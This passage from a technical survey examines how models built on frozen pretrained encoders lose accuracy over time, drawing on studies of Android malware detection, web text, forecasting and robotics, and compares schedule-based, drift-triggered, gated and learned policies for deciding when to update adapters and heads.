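López-Cifuentes and colleagues also found that one TESSERA model's scores changed by 7.6 to 18.6 points depending on evaluation choices that earlier papers had left unstated, including how to split the data and how to average the scores. Shifts this large are a good reason to keep the refitted-head test identical in every window.

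### Android apps

An app encoder faces less familiar inputs than a satellite encoder, because later apps can contain features that were absent from the pretraining data. *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (Fu, Pei and Tanha, 2026) provides an example. The study sorted each app's low-level instructions into 17 categories and recorded which sequences of three categories occurred. There are 17³ = 4,913 possible sequences, but the study kept only the 2,750 that appeared in its training apps. If a later app contains one of the other 2,163, that sequence is left out of the encoder's input, and no adapter or head can recover it.

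The dataset contained 40,000 apps from 2021 to 2024, one in ten of them malicious, and 4,000 apps from 2024 were held out for testing. Instruction sequences, function calls and permissions each had a separate encoder, trained with BYOL. In this method, a network learns to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on a differently altered version of the same app. A logistic regression then classified apps from the three encoders' combined output of 384 numbers.

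| Model | F1 | Recall (share of malware caught) | Precision (share of alarms that are correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoders and logistic regression | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Random forest on the original features | 83% | 73% | 97% |

By these figures, the frozen encoders missed about 44 of the 400 malicious apps in the test set, and the forest missed about 108. The frozen encoders also raised about 44 false alarms, compared with about 9 for the forest. Lowering the forest's alarm threshold might narrow the gap in F1 by catching more malware in exchange for more false alarms.

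The time between training and testing is short. The collection has only 400 malicious apps from 2024, all in the test set, so the training malware dates from 2021–2023. Most of it is from 2021, and only 211 samples are from 2023, but the harmless training apps include 5,400 from 2024. The study therefore tests whether a detector can recognise the following year's malware, but it does not show how performance changes from year to year.

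The dates of the malware are also uncertain. For 383 of the 400 malicious test apps, the date is when someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and that can be well after the app's release. Fu and colleagues checked all dates against the newest Android function each app uses, since an app cannot be older than the functions it calls. This catches dates that are too early but not ones that are too late.

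Sabbah and colleagues followed a frozen encoder for much longer, from 2011 to 2020, but they also updated the parts after it.

### Language models and the age of their pretraining text

Research on text separates the age of the pretraining data from the age of the labels. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) studied the effect of training and testing on data from different years, using eight tasks in four areas of language. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, also varied the year of the pretraining text. They pretrained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. For each of five tasks involving news, Twitter posts or scientific papers, they fine-tuned every model on labelled data from each available year and tested it on every year.

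One study measured temporal degradation, the expected loss of performance when the training and test data are one year further apart. The average loss was 2.8 for the fine-tuning data, about seven times the 0.4 for the pretraining data.

This supports the basic idea of a frozen encoder, which is to update the labels often and repeat pretraining rarely. But the ratio varied widely between tasks. On one news task the two figures were 5.6 and 0.6, while on the scientific task they were almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.23.

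The loss of 0.4 a year persisted even when Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on fresh labels. A new head on a frozen encoder changes far less of the model, so it is unlikely to do better. The loss was steeper when the test data were newer than the pretraining text, as they always are in deployment, than when they were older.

For a much smaller model of 20 million parameters, the average degradation from old pretraining text was only 0.08, with almost no correlation between age and performance. Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to learn the details that go out of date. Small encoders might therefore age more slowly, though possibly because they learn less.

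Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, repeated the pretraining comparison year by year. For each of three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, they trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year's text. They then computed

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s. The model trained on year t serves as a reference model, so this excess loss leaves out the effect of some years being harder to predict.

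In all three collections, the excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between training and test years, and it grew faster when models trained on earlier text predicted later text than in the reverse direction. Each model trained on text from a single year, so the advantage of recent models cannot come from having more data, as it might in the Stanford scaling experiment.

Thomas and colleagues also measured drift directly in the output of a frozen encoder. They ran each year's documents through an existing text encoder and averaged the representations. The average moved away from its 2013 position almost every year, and the total movement was comparable to the distance between different collections. Some of this movement comes from how the text was gathered. The mix of topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage. That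 year, the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

A fixed model does not always perform worse on newer data. Thomas and colleagues scored two versions of GPT-5.6 on test questions grouped by year. On later years, both did worse at predicting citations in scientific papers but better at answering questions about the news. Across 19 open models and 12 dated datasets, the previous year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. A team forecasting its own model's accuracy should therefore rely more on its latest window than on a long-run average.

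Other work also shows that the losses depend on the task. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for updating language models on dated web text, cites earlier experiments that showed this for social media, science, news and food reviews. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes a study in which language models became substantially less accurate on questions from 2020 to 2024. The decline accelerated after each model's training cutoff and persisted even when the model could look up documents.

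### The results side by side

The losses below use different measures, so they cannot be ranked against one another. Years elapsed are counted from the end of the training data to the test data.

| Domain and study | Years elapsed | What was frozen | Loss or later score | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, Guo and colleagues | 5–9 | Encoder and heads from 2009–2012 | AUROC down 3% on average where models visibly declined, and 7.3% for readmission | Count-based features, also unchanged: down 7% on average and 4.4% for readmission |
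| School portraits, Yao and colleagues | Up to 43 | Whole model after training | Self-supervised models scored 78.4–78.6% on later years | Ordinary training: 79.5%, down from 98.0% |
| Land use, Yao and colleagues | 1–2 | Whole model after training | Self-supervised models scored 44.8–44.9% on later years | Ordinary training: 54.1%, down from 58.1% |
| Crops, Goyal and colleagues | 1–2 | Encoder, and classifier from 2017–2021 | Macro-F1 of 0.95 on later years | Hand-designed features: 0.61–0.64 |
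| Wildfires, Stark and colleagues | 1 | Encoder, and head from one 2023 fire | AUROC lower by 0.040 (TESSERA) or 0.103 (AlphaEarth) | Head trained on the 2024 fire itself |
| Android malware, Fu and colleagues | About 1 for malware, less for harmless apps | Encoders and head | F1 of 89% on 2024 apps, with no decay measured | Random forest on the original features: 83% |
| Language tasks, Longpre and colleagues | Varies by task | Nothing: old pretraining text, then fine-tuning of all weights | 0.4 per year of age in the pretraining text | Models pretrained on text from closer to the test year |
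| Web text, Thomas and colleagues | Up to 12 | Whole model after pretraining on one year | Excess loss that grows with every added year | Model pretrained on the test year |

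## Deciding when to update and which parts

Every update takes labels, computing time and checks before release, so a loss of accuracy does not by itself justify an update, even if a new head could repair it. A team needs a rule that weighs the resources an update takes against the errors it would prevent. Four kinds of rule are common.

| Policy | When the model changes | Labels needed to decide |
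|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | At set intervals | None |
| Drift threshold | When a drift score or an error rate passes a limit | None for input drift, a steady supply for error rates |
| Gate on measured gain | When a trained candidate beats the current model on held-out data | A held-out sample, plus the labels that trained the candidate |
| Learned controller | When a trained program selects an update | Usually a labelled sample from every window |

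### What an update has to earn

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put the cost of updates and the cost of errors into one sum over T windows:

total cost = α · (number of updates) + Σ (error rate in each window)

α is the cost of one update divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a window wrong. If a window has 10,000 predictions, each error costs $1, and an update costs $5,000, then α = 0.5.

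Let L be the largest difference in error rate between two models trained one window apart, when both predict the same window. If an update replaces the current model with one trained a windows later, and the new model stays in use for u windows, the update can lower the summed error by at most L · a · u. It can be worthwhile only if this reduction is at least α, the penalty for each update, so a · u must be at least α/L. With α = 0.5 and L = 0.02, a · u must be at least 25, which allows only one update in ten windows, near the middle. Regol and colleagues give a simpler but looser limit on the number of updates over T windows, T − √(α/L), which allows five in this example.

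If a small update, such as retraining the head, costs 500 dollars, α falls to 0.05 and a · u only has to reach 2.5, so updating every second window can be worth the cost. A team can estimate L from past data by training a head on each old window and scoring it on later windows.

Regol and colleagues built a rule that forecasts the cost of updating and of not updating. They train a model on each of a few early windows and score it on the later ones. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from the model's training window, the test window, the gap between them and statistics on how far the data have shifted. At each new window, the rule estimates the distribution of total cost with and without an update, and triggers an update if the 95th percentile is lower with the update.

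The forecasting rule was tested on predicting whether the electricity price in New South Wales would rise or fall. It was compared with ADWIN, a standard detector that raises an alarm when the average of recent data differs too much from that of slightly older data. At α = 0.1, the forecasting rule updated 2.5 times on average for a total cost of 2.24, and ADWIN updated once for a total cost of 2.47. The best schedule chosen with hindsight updated 5.6 times for a total cost of 1.93. At α = 0.9, the best schedule made no updates and had a total cost of 2.68. The forecasting rule almost never updated, and its total cost was 2.69. ADWIN does not use α, so it still updated once, and its total cost was 3.27.

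The forecasting rule had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. It needs a history of trained models, which takes a lot of compute to build when each model is a whole network. With a frozen encoder, each past model is only a head that the team can train on stored representations.

### Schedules and drift thresholds

A new system has no such history, so the practical choice is usually between retraining on a schedule and retraining when monitoring triggers it. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two, allowing each policy at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. A linear classifier predicted 10,000 examples in order and stayed fixed between retrainings. The relation between inputs and labels began to change halfway through. One trigger retrained the model when the error rate over the last 200 predictions passed 27%, and the other when ADWIN detected a change in the errors. The table gives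 accuracy after the change began.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Alternating between two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly outperformed the triggers under sudden and gradual change. The triggers did better when the data alternated, but the difference was not statistically significant. In similar simulations built on network-intrusion and loan records, the schedule also had the highest average accuracy.

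The error threshold triggered retraining too easily, while ADWIN triggered it too rarely. When a new model could enter service quickly, the error threshold used up all its retrainings before the change and had none left afterwards. This was partly because its limit of 27% was too close to the normal error rate of 23.8%. Over 200 predictions, chance alone moves the measured rate by about three points in either direction, so false alarms were bound to occur. Measuring over 2,000 predictions would reduce the chance variation to about one point but slow the reaction. ADWIN used only 30% of its allowance under gradual change.

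The interval between scheduled retrainings also has to be longer than the time it takes to train, check and release a model. In the slowest of the main settings, a new model took effect 520 steps after the decision to retrain, and no other retraining could start in the meantime. A schedule with a 500-step interval therefore skipped every other retraining and made about 10 updates instead of the planned 20.

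When the classifier also took a small training step after every labelled example, none of 54 comparisons between retraining policies showed a practically important difference, including those with no retraining. A linear head on a frozen encoder is the same kind of model, so a team that receives labels promptly could probably update the head continuously without a retraining policy. Dasari's labels arrived immediately after each prediction, but malware labels often take weeks.

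*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) gives more favorable evidence for drift triggers. It compares no retraining, retraining at every interval, and retraining only after a drift alarm, using four kinds of classifier on 20 combinations of malware families. The three drift detectors use no labels. One draws a boundary around normal data and tracks the ratio of samples outside it to samples inside. Retraining after alarms was only slightly less accurate than retraining at every interval and required fewer retrainings.

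The two results are compatible because scheduled retraining happened more often than alarm-triggered retraining in the malware experiment, whereas Dasari gave every policy the same number of updates. Alarms can save work by skipping periods with little drift, but a regular schedule can still work better when the number of updates is fixed.

### Gating on measured gain

A team that updates on a schedule or after an alarm commits to the update before knowing whether it helps. With a gate, the team first trains a candidate, compares it with the current model on held-out data, and discards it if it isn't better.

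Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, used such a gate for language models that choose among a fixed list of answers, such as the topic of a news item. The base model stays frozen and training changes only a LoRA adapter. For each new kind of data, the procedure trains on 300 labelled items, mixed with stored examples from earlier data, and compares the candidate with the current model on 80 others. It keeps the candidate only if two conditions hold:

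- A one-sided sign test on the 80 items gives p < 0.10.
- Accuracy on stored examples from earlier data falls by no more than 5 points.

The sign test counts only the items on which exactly one of the two models is right. Suppose the candidate alone is right on 9 and the current model alone on 3. If the models were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the candidate would occur with probability 0.073, so the candidate passes. With a 12 to 6 split, the gain is still 7.5 points, but the probability is 0.119 and the candidate fails.

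Saeed and colleagues tested the gate on a sequence of four stages, in one of which the data had not changed. With the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open language model, the gate rejected the update at that stage in all three runs and accepted the other three updates, which gained 11 to 33 points on the held-out items. Final accuracy averaged 70.5%, against 66.3% to 68.1% for five methods that updated at every stage. Most of that advantage came from how the adapter was trained. Removing the gate lowered the average by only 1.2 points and improved the result in one of the three runs.

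Replacing the gate with one that updates the model only when it has got worse lowered performance by 4.6 points. On a set of customer requests, some of which matched none of the listed answers, the model's accuracy had not fallen, so the alternative gate never updated it. But training raised held-out accuracy there by 17 to 26 points. A drift threshold has the same weakness, because neither a change in the data nor a drop in accuracy measures how much an update would help.

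The gate was too strict for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, a stronger model. It rejected updates for financial news in all three runs because gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points on 80 items were not significant. The gated model scored 0.4 to 1.4 points below the methods that always updated, although those differences were not significant either. A team should expect small gains from regular updates, so it needs several hundred held-out labels to detect them.

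The errors that the two limits allow can add up over a long deployment. At p < 0.10, testing ten useless candidates would produce at least one false acceptance about 65% of the time. If each candidate may lose 5 points on old data relative to the model it replaces, a series of accepted updates can lose far more. Comparing every candidate with the original model as well would limit the total loss.

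#### Which detectors notice a change in class frequencies

Saeed and colleagues also tested how quickly detectors notice different shifts. Each stream of inputs had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 that could come from shifted data. With the smaller model, a detector that tracked how far each input lay from familiar ones raised an alarm in 97% of the streams where the topic changed, after about 12 items.

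When only the class frequencies changed, that detector and the confidence-based ones raised an alarm in at most 1% of streams. Each input still resembled familiar ones, and the model was as confident as before. A test on the predicted labels caught 95% of these shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 items. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, against a target of 5%.

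The test that worked counts the predicted labels in the last 50 items and compares them with the usual counts. If a malware detector normally flags 40% of apps, it should flag about 20 of 50. If it flags 8, the statistic is (8 − 20)²/20 + (42 − 30)²/30 = 12. A value at least this large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 windows.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance that Sabbah and colleagues compute on representations can respond to a change in class frequencies, because it compares whole windows. If one number in z is 0 for harmless apps and 1 for malicious ones, and the malicious share falls from 40% to 10%, the distance is 0.3. A change in the apps themselves can produce the same score, but it may call for retraining and not just rescaled class probabilities. In the experiments with language models, changes in class frequencies did not lower accuracy.

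### Learned controllers

A controller can be trained to choose when to update, instead of following a handwritten rule. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) trains one to decide, after each batch of 200 flights, whether to update a linear model that predicts delays. The controller estimates the reward of each choice from drift and performance measurements, and adds a bonus to choices it has little data on. It updated the model after 1.6% of batches, compared with 9.9% for a fixed schedule, and had a higher F1 (0.207 against 0.172).

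The model was too weak for this comparison of update policies to show much. Every policy that updated had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) between 0.50 and 0.51, where 0.50 is chance. About 17.5% of flights were late, so flagging every flight as late would have given an F1 of about 0.30, higher than the F1 of any policy.

The controller made about 8 updates when its reward measured changes in F1. Rewarding changes in plain accuracy instead led to about 169 updates and a lower final F1. Because the choice of reward can determine how often a controller updates, a team has to justify that choice as carefully as it would a threshold.

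### Ten years of updates to an Android detector

The fullest test of these choices on a frozen encoder is the Android malware experiment by Sabbah and colleagues. After pretraining on data from 2008 to 2010, they updated the detector once for each year from 2011 to 2020. They repeated this on four feature sets, made up of static features (taken from the app's files) and dynamic features (recorded while the app runs), each from an emulator (software that imitates a phone) and from a real device. They probably used *KronoDroid*, a public dataset that covers the same years and device types. Its emulator version has 28,745 malicious and 35,246 harmless apps, and its real-device version has 41,382 malicious and 36,755 harmless apps.

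In each year the controller chose one of five actions.

| Action | Passes through the training sample | Assigned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Retrain the head | 2 | 0.5 |
| Retrain the adapter | 3 | 1.0 |
| Retrain both | 3 | 1.5 |
| Reset the adapter, then retrain both | 3 | 2.5 |

Each yearly step worked as follows.

1. Split the year's labelled apps into a training part and an evaluation part, using at most 2,000 apps from each.
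2. Score the current detector on the evaluation part and on the memory set, a fixed, class-balanced sample of apps from 2008 to 2010.
3. Give the controller ten numbers: balanced accuracy and macro-F1 on the evaluation part, balanced accuracy on the memory set, four drift scores, the previous action, its cost, and the number of years since the last update of both parts.
4. Carry out the chosen action on the training part.
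5. Score the detector again and compute the reward.

With the published weights, the reward is

R = 0.5F + 0.5B + 0.5M + (B − B₀) + 0.5(M − M₀) − 0.02 · cost

where F is macro-F1, B is balanced accuracy on the evaluation part and M is balanced accuracy on the memory set, all after the action. B₀ and M₀ are the values before it. Suppose retraining both parts raises B from 0.60 to 0.66 and F from 0.50 to 0.58, but lowers M from 0.80 to 0.77. The reward is 1.02, against 0.95 for doing nothing.

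The formula penalises retraining only slightly. Retraining both parts lowers the reward by 0.03, and a gain of 0.02 in balanced accuracy offsets that because B appears in two terms. The controller is a small network that turns the ten numbers into a probability for each action. Sabbah and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, while limiting how much the network changes at each step.

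The table compares the controller with six fixed rules. It lists balanced accuracy followed by macro-F1. Both scores summarise performance over the ten years and are averaged over six random seeds.

| Policy | Total cost | Emulator, static | Emulator, dynamic | Real device, static | Real device, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.69 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.38 |
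| Head every year | 5 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 0.45 |
| Adapter every year | 10 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.44 |
| Both every year | 15 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.39 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.43 |
| Both every second year | 7.5 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.61 / 0.47 |
| Drift threshold | 15 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.39 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.43 |
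| Controller | 3.75 to 12 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.46 |

On static features, retraining the head every year brought most of the gain in balanced accuracy. Retraining the adapter instead added 0.05 to 0.06 to macro-F1 at twice the cost, and retraining both added little more. Retraining only the head every year also scored higher on both measures than a larger update every second year, at two-thirds of the cost.

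The controller had no clear advantage on static features. On the real device, its balanced accuracy was never higher than that of the yearly adapter update, and its average cost was 12, compared with 10 for the yearly update. Its cost ranged from 8.5 to 16 between seeds. Retraining both parts every year would cost less than 16, so the controller must have reset the adapter at least once in the run that cost 16.

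Dynamic features from the emulator gave scores near chance under every policy. With no updates, balanced accuracy was 0.500 in all six seeds, which suggests that the detector gave nearly every app the same label. Head updates raised balanced accuracy to 0.55 at a cost of 5, and the controller reached 0.53 at an average cost of 11.2. The choice of policy matters little when the features or the representation contain so little information about the label.

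The controller's best result was on dynamic features from the real device, where it had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.63, at an average cost of 3.75. In one seed it never updated the detector, so its scores were the same as those of the no-update rule. Its balanced accuracy was higher than that of yearly head updates in three seeds, equal in one and lower in two.

#### Why the two measures disagree

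On those real-device dynamic features, leaving the model unchanged gave higher balanced accuracy but lower macro-F1 than retraining the adapter or both parts, in every seed. The two measures can rank these options differently because balanced accuracy depends only on the share of each class that the detector gets right, while F1 also depends on how common each class is.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 apps, 200 are malicious. Detector P catches 180 of the malicious apps but passes 256 of the 800 harmless ones. Detector Q catches 24 malicious apps and passes 768 harmless ones.

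| Detector | Malware caught | Harmless apps passed | Balanced accuracy | F1, malware | F1, harmless | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 32% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Q | 12% | 96% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

P has the better balanced accuracy and Q the better macro-F1, but neither is usable. The updates may have moved the detector from something like P to something like Q, since training on a sample with more harmless than malicious apps pushes the head towards calling uncertain apps harmless. A team would need the share of malware caught and the share of false alarms for each year to check this, because neither summary score shows them separately.

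#### How far the results can be trusted

Sabbah and colleagues tested each year's detector after training it on labelled apps from that year. The test apps were separate from the training apps, but a detector deployed during 2015 could have learned only from labels up to 2014. The table therefore probably shows a larger gain from updating over doing nothing than a deployed detector would get. Testing each updated detector on the following year's apps would remove the advantage of same-year labels.

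The controller very likely trained on the years on which it was scored. A deployment has ten steps, one per year, so its 4,096 training steps amount to about 410 passes through a decade. A single pass could not have trained it, because the method collects 64 steps before it first updates the network. Sabbah and colleagues describe no separate years for training. If the controller trained on 2011 to 2020, its choices reflect how each action turned out in those years, which no deployed system can know in advance.

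Even with that probable advantage, it did not clearly beat the best fixed rule in any of the four settings. A fair test would train it on earlier years or another dataset and score it on later years. Regol and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning suits this problem, because a team usually has only 10 to 20 past models and datasets to learn from.

The costs are also assigned rather than measured. Resetting the adapter before retraining both parts takes almost no extra computation, but it raises the assigned cost from 1.5 to 2.5. A team could instead measure α for each action in money or staff time and check whether the ranking of policies changes. The experiment has no fully retrained model for comparison, so it can only rank small updates against one another.

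The largest omission from the units is labelling. The controller needs a labelled evaluation sample every year, even when it decides not to update. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store and that an average company can review about 80 a day by hand. At that rate, 2,000 evaluation labels take 25 days and the 2,000 training labels take another 25. A fixed schedule of head updates needs only the training labels, and a team with little review capacity could use some of the time it saves to label a held-out sample for a gate.

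## Training an update: labels, feedback and forgetting

An update trains the current adapter and head on a new window of data and produces replacements that the team may release. The computation is quick when the encoder is frozen. The harder parts are finding a reliable training signal and keeping what the model learned from earlier windows.

### The steps of one update

1. Remove duplicates from the window's labelled data, then split it into a training part and a test part. The two Android collections used in *ADAPT* originally contained duplicates, and a copy in each part raises the test score even if the model has learned nothing general. If the examples are dated, test on the latest ones.
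2. Run the encoder once over every example and store the representations.
3. Choose the starting values. A warm start keeps the current adapter. A reset sets W_up back to zero, so that A(z) = z again.
4. Train for a few passes. Sabbah and colleagues made three passes over at most 2,000 apps, which is about 190 steps with 32 apps per step.
5. Score the old and new versions on the test part and on the memory set.
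6. Release the new version or discard it, and keep the old one either way. An adapter and head with 2,258 parameters take up 9 kilobytes, so a team can store every version it has released.

A warm start suits gradual drift because the existing correction is nearly right, so a few labels may be enough to update it. It also keeps any errors the adapter learned from earlier bad labels. A reset removes those errors, but the team then has to retrain the head too. For example, if the old adapter adds 2 to one number in z and the head flags apps whose corrected number is above 3, it flags apps whose original number is above 1. After a reset, the same head flags only apps whose original number is above 3. Sabbah and colleagues let their controller reset the adapter, but none of their fixed rules did so every year, so their results don't show which start works better.

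The memory set is useful as a check only if the team never trains on it. Suppose it has 500 apps, of which 25 are classified correctly only by the old version and 10 only by the new version. The new version is 3 points less accurate, and a split at least this unfavourable would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the loss is probably real. How much the loss matters depends on whether similar apps still arrive. A detector loses little if it stops recognising a malware family that has nearly died out, as dowgin had by 2017. The memory set of Sabbah and colleagues covers only 2008 to 2010, so it can't be used to check whether an update in 2018 has damaged what the detector learned in 2014. Adding a small sample from every window would fix this.

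### Feedback that arrives by itself

In forecasting, no analyst has to supply the correct answer. A utility that forecasts demand for the next 30 hours can check the forecast 30 hours later. Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, use this feedback to correct large pretrained forecasters whose weights stay frozen. Their method, ELF (first posted as AdapTS), trains a second, linear forecaster on the series itself and averages the two forecasts. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*, describe five ways to adapt a pretrained forecaster: combining models, as ELF does, or changing the forecaster's parameters, input, output or size.

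The linear forecaster has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient steps:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X holds 520 consecutive past values, the matching row of Y holds the values that followed, and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. ELF first converts both to frequencies and drops the highest ones, which makes the matrices smaller. Every 200 time steps, it updates XᵀX and XᵀY with the newest data and recomputes W. Because these sums cover all the data seen so far, W is the same as if ELF had fitted the whole history at once, so this part of the system cannot forget earlier data.

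Each forecaster k gets a weight proportional to exp(−η · total loss of k), where η sets how fast the weights react to errors. If η = 1 and the total loss is 2.0 for the frozen model and 1.5 for the linear model, the frozen model gets a weight of 0.38. If its loss over the last few updates was 0.5 against the linear model's 1.0, a weight based on those updates alone would be 0.62. ELF computes both weights and blends them according to which has worked better, so it can react to a sudden change without ignoring the longer record.

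Lee and colleagues tested the method with five pretrained forecasters on nine datasets and three forecast lengths. The error fell in all 129 combinations they report, by between 0.1% and 52%. An update took 0.38 seconds on two CPUs. With the forecaster TTM, the method was about 2,500 times faster than online fine-tuning and, on the four transformer-temperature datasets, 5.9% more accurate on average.

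Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, got a very different result on several of the same datasets. They froze a forecaster called SiMBA, put a small LoRA adapter on its output layer, and trained the adapter on each new forecast error. One version updated at every step. The other, Black-Mamba, updated only after errors had built up, using the running total

u_t = λu_{t−1} + s_t

where s_t measures the latest error and λ is below 1. With λ = 0.8 and a threshold of 3, a single error of 2 fades without triggering an update, whereas a steady error of 0.8 triggers one after seven steps.

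On seven of eight real datasets, the frozen model, Black-Mamba and updating at every step had the same mean squared error to three decimal places. On the eighth, exchange rates, updating at every step raised the error from 0.761 to 0.766. Adaptation clearly helped on seven artificial streams with built-in drift. For example, when the data switched between regimes, the error fell from 1.912 to 0.564 with Black-Mamba and to 0.562 with updating at every step. Across the seven streams, Black-Mamba made 52% as many updates as updating at every step and kept 98.9% of the gain.

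The two studies' results probably differ because their frozen models had different training data. Soriano and colleagues trained SiMBA on the earlier part of each dataset, so there was little left to learn unless the series changed, and their checks found material drift only in exchange rates and road traffic. Nearly all of the pretrained forecasters that ELF corrected had never been trained on the test series. Lee and colleagues also found that the weight on the frozen model usually fell over time as the linear model received more data. Much of ELF's gain may therefore come from fitting a new series, which a team could do once, and only part from tracking drift.

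Soriano and colleagues also argue that constant updating can do harm by fitting noise. Their evidence comes from exchange-rate forecasts at one length, where constant updating was 1.8% worse than Black-Mamba in squared error (p = 0.056) and 0.6% worse in absolute error (p = 0.039). They chose the direction of each test after seeing the difference, so both p-values should be doubled. The other three forecast lengths showed no significant difference.

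#### Learning from three episodes

A robot also gets feedback without human labeling, because it can see what its actions did. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) adapted a world model, which predicts how the camera view will change after an action. A frozen DINOv3 encoder turns each image into representations, and a frozen predictor estimates the representations of the next image. To push a box to a marker, the robot samples possible actions and carries out the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

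The researchers then changed the physics by hiding a weight in the box or laying a cloth under half of its track. They trained two sets of adapters, one inside the predictor and one on its output. Together, the adapters had 29.2 million parameters, 4.5% as many as the frozen predictor. The loss was the difference between the predicted and actual next representation, so they needed neither labels nor a measurement of the change. After each of three pushing attempts, they trained the inner adapters for 25 steps, froze them, and trained the output adapters for 25 steps.

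On the real robot, the three attempts supplied only 24 frames.

| Method | Hidden weight, simulation | Hidden weight, real robot | Cloth, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| LoRA | 32.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Adapters inside and outside, trained together | 44.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Adapters inside and outside, trained in turn | 56.7% | 90.0% | 100% |

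Each figure is the share of successful pushes. In simulation, the best method's result has a standard deviation of 13 points across three training runs, so results on the real robot could also vary if the team repeated the training.

Lower prediction error did not guarantee better control. In simulation, Suliga and colleagues also trained the same adapters on the ordinary box, without the hidden weight. These achieved 95% of the error reduction for the side camera and 72% for the wrist camera, but succeeded in only 6% of pushes with the weighted box, compared with 72% for adapters trained on the weighted box. A team that trains on prediction errors should judge the update by performance on the final task, using attempts it did not train on.

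### Training without new labels

Malware detectors get no such feedback, because nothing flags the malicious apps they miss. One substitute is the pseudo-label, the model's own prediction treated as the correct label. Usually a program pseudo-labels only inputs on which the model is confident, adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

When a detector is retrained on its own labels, its errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose a new trojan family resembles torch apps, and the detector gives 80 of the family's 100 apps a 98% probability of being harmless. A rule that accepts labels above 97% turns those 80 trojans into training examples of harmless apps. After retraining, the detector will probably pass the other 20 as well. A 99% threshold would keep these 80 out, but it would still admit any trojan scored above 99% and leave fewer new examples to learn from. On a collection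 of Windows files in *ADAPT*, one self-training method ended up flagging 91.8% of harmless files, while an XGBoost model (an ensemble of decision trees) that was never updated flagged 3.6%.

The method that *ADAPT* proposes uses a separate threshold for each class, because drift affects malware more than harmless apps. It accepts a harmless label only at a probability of roughly 0.96 to 0.98, but accepts a malware label from about 0.63 to 0.70. Each month it moves the threshold τ towards the average probability μ for that class:

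new τ = λμ + (1 − λ)τ

With λ = 0.5, a malware threshold of 0.70 and an average of 0.60, the new threshold is 0.65. The method always keeps the original labelled data in training. It also adds altered copies of apps and blends of pairs of apps, which makes the model less overconfident. The table compares the method with a model that was never updated and one retrained on true labels.

| Data and model | Never updated | Pseudo-labels | True labels |
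|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2019–2021, XGBoost | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android apps, 2012–2018, neural network | 57.0 | 76.8 | 89.0 |
| Windows files, 2018, XGBoost | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |

Measured by F1, pseudo-labels recovered between half and two-thirds of the gain from true labels on the Android data. On the Windows files, they scored slightly higher than true labels, probably because the model trained on true labels did not use the altered and blended examples.

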